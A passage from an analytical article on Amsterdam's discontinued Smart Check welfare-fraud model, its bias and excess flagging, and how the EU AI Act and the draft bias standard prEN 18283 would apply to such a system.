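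The sources also disagree about how well the model worked. Openresearch.amsterdam reports that it seemed to do better than the old method, with fewer wrong flags. Lighthouse Reports found that it flagged more people than caseworkers did and was right about as often, which would mean more wrong flags. The Lighthouse account is more convincing because it includes a likely cause. More than half of the training examples were suspicious, a far higher share than among ordinary applicants, so the threshold of 0.56 was probably too low. A higher threshold could have fixed the excess flagging, but a low threshold would not explain why the bias changed direction.

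The city also could not tell whether caseworkers would have treated the same applicants more fairly, because, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model had completely replaced their selection during the pilot.

Groot Wassink stopped the pilot in late November 2023, and the city council agreed in April 2024 not to continue. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The register now lists the model as out of use. The city last changed the entry in September 2025, but it still includes claims from before the pilot that the model treats groups more equally and judges applications better than staff do.

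### The same project under the AI Act

If Amsterdam introduced such a model after 2 December 2027, it would be both the provider and the deployer of a high-risk AI system. The city had already taken many of the steps that the AI Act will require.

Article 10 sets requirements for the data, and Davenport's *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, a set of slides by the head of the working group on the European bias standard, reproduces some of them. Providers must state what they assume the data measure, assess whether the data are suitable, examine them for bias and take measures against it. Amsterdam clearly did the last two. To do the first, it would have had to decide whether "investigation-worthy" measured a faulty application or an investigator's opinion. An assessment of suitability should have shown that the training data contained far too many suspicious cases.

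But Article 10 concerns the data used to train and test a system, and Smart Check's reweighted version passed on that data. The pilot's results would come under the separate duty to monitor a system in use. Meding's *It's complicated* (2025) finds that the Act's rules on input data and on monitoring outputs are often inconsistent with each other.

Article 4a, which has applied since July 2026, sets conditions for using specially protected data to look for bias. Amsterdam would not have needed it to compare men with women or Dutch with foreign nationals, because the GDPR gives sex and nationality no special protection. It would need Article 4a to compare ethnic groups, for instance to see how the model treats Dutch citizens with Surinamese parents. In the text that Future of Life Institute reproduces, the main conditions are these:

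- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The provider limits re-use of the data, protects them with measures such as pseudonyms, and controls and documents who has access.
- No other party receives or sees them.
- The provider deletes them once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if their retention period ends.
- Its records explain why it needed them.

The ban on sharing would keep such data from journalists, but Amsterdam ran outsiders' tests itself and released only totals, which looks compatible with the ban. The deletion rule is more of a problem because bias can return. Amsterdam thought it had corrected the bias in 2022, but a year later the bias was back. A provider that had deleted its data on ethnic origin in the meantime would have to collect them again to find out what went wrong. Amsterdam had trouble even without this rule, because it could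 no longer reproduce how it had divided its cases between training and testing.

The fundamental-rights assessment under Article 27 would require the city to describe how it planned to use the system, whom the system might harm and how, who would oversee it, and what would happen if the harm occurred. Amsterdam carried out a human rights assessment and a data protection assessment. Since the 2026 amendment, an authority may refer to its data protection assessment or copy parts of it into the fundamental-rights assessment, and the EU's AI Office has to supply a questionnaire. Article 27 doesn't oblige an authority to consult the people affected or to abandon a system they object to, so the Participation Council's advice would have had no more force than it did in 2022.

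### A standard for "unwanted" bias

None of these articles specifies which measure of fairness a provider should use. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) criticises this omission. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are supposed to supply the technical detail in prEN 18283, a standard on managing bias that the Commission requested to support the Act's rules on data.

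The German standards institute, DIN, released an English version of the draft in November. According to DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the draft defines concepts, measures and requirements for assessing and treating bias in data and algorithm design. This includes any bias that the provider and the deployer count as "unwanted" in their own specification of the system. Critics can object that this leaves the choice of measure to the companies. A firm that had built Smart Check could specify equal accuracy of flags, improve on that measure, and exclude from its specification the much higher risk that innocent foreigners would be flagged.

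The wording may not go that far, because "includes" could also cover bias that a company has not specified. Article 10 also refers to discrimination prohibited by EU law, which a company cannot opt out of. A company that followed the standard would be presumed to comply with the AI Act but not with the equality directives, so a victim could still sue. However, the company would have a certificate of good practice and would have chosen its own measure of bias.

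A single fairness measure for everyone would cause other problems. Spreading pointless investigations evenly makes sense for welfare checks, but a hospital looking for patients at risk should worry more about those it misses. Davis and Schmidt (2025) warn in *Standardised bias?* that the standards may be either too vague to guide anyone or too prescriptive for the variety of systems. They also doubt that technical bodies have the legitimacy to settle questions the legislature left open. Equinet's guide for equality bodies, *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias* (2025), lists matching fairness measures to the law among the unsolved problems.

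A compromise would be to let companies choose a fairness measure but require them to publish their results on the others. Teodorescu and colleagues propose something similar, a public dashboard with several fairness measures and a note on whether anyone has audited them. Such a dashboard would have shown Smart Check's 30% next to the 70%.

It also matters who writes the standard. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) found that the bodies working on AI standards are heavily skewed towards the technology industry, and a complaint to the European Ombudsman argues that the public should know the experts' affiliations. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) asked for more guidance on reducing bias after seeing a working draft in March, according to CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act*. There may be few chances left to change the text, because key AI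 standards can now skip the final formal vote if national members approve them in the public enquiry, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

### Success of the safeguards, or proof against the system

Amsterdam's decision to stop can be seen as a success, because the city looked for bias, found it, and ended the check after fewer than 1,600 applications. Rotterdam, by contrast, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. In Utrecht, auditors found that the city had rules for algorithms but applied them inconsistently and mostly failed to follow up on risks (Gemeente Utrecht, *Verantwoord omgaan met algoritmes*, 2025).

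However, none of the tests or assessments required the city to stop. De Koning's team wanted about another year to improve the model. Groot Wassink, the alderman, refused, saying that other parties would rightly have criticised him if he had defended a biased algorithm. He might have agreed if the childcare benefits scandal had not still been fresh in people's minds.

De Zwart thought the city had used every tool that experts in responsible AI recommend and "continued with something that is fundamentally a bad idea". In November 2023 he advised the city to stop, arguing that the model would inevitably risk automating unequal treatment and that the city had not shown it was useful enough to justify that risk.

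De Zwart's first reason would also rule out using caseworkers. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, points out that the city went back to a process that is also biased, and that many of de Zwart's concerns apply to it too. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council would not dispute that bias, since the council had always said that the existing process discriminated. De Zwart's second reason is stronger, because a model that finds errors no more reliably than caseworkers and sends more people to investigators offers little to justify any risk of discrimination.

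One short pilot with a badly set threshold cannot show that a fair model is impossible, but Amsterdam does not plan to try again. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, said of using AI to evaluate applicants, "We're not going to do that anymore." De Zwart would prefer an algorithm that looks for people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Its mistakes would do less harm, because a person it wrongly selected would get an unnecessary letter instead of a visit from an investigator.

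The caseworkers are again choosing whom to investigate. Years before the pilot, the city council had asked how the city prevented bias in handling welfare applications (letter from Gemeente Amsterdam, 2020). The work on Smart Check then produced figures on that bias, and the city promised a report on it. By June 2025, the city had postponed the report several times.
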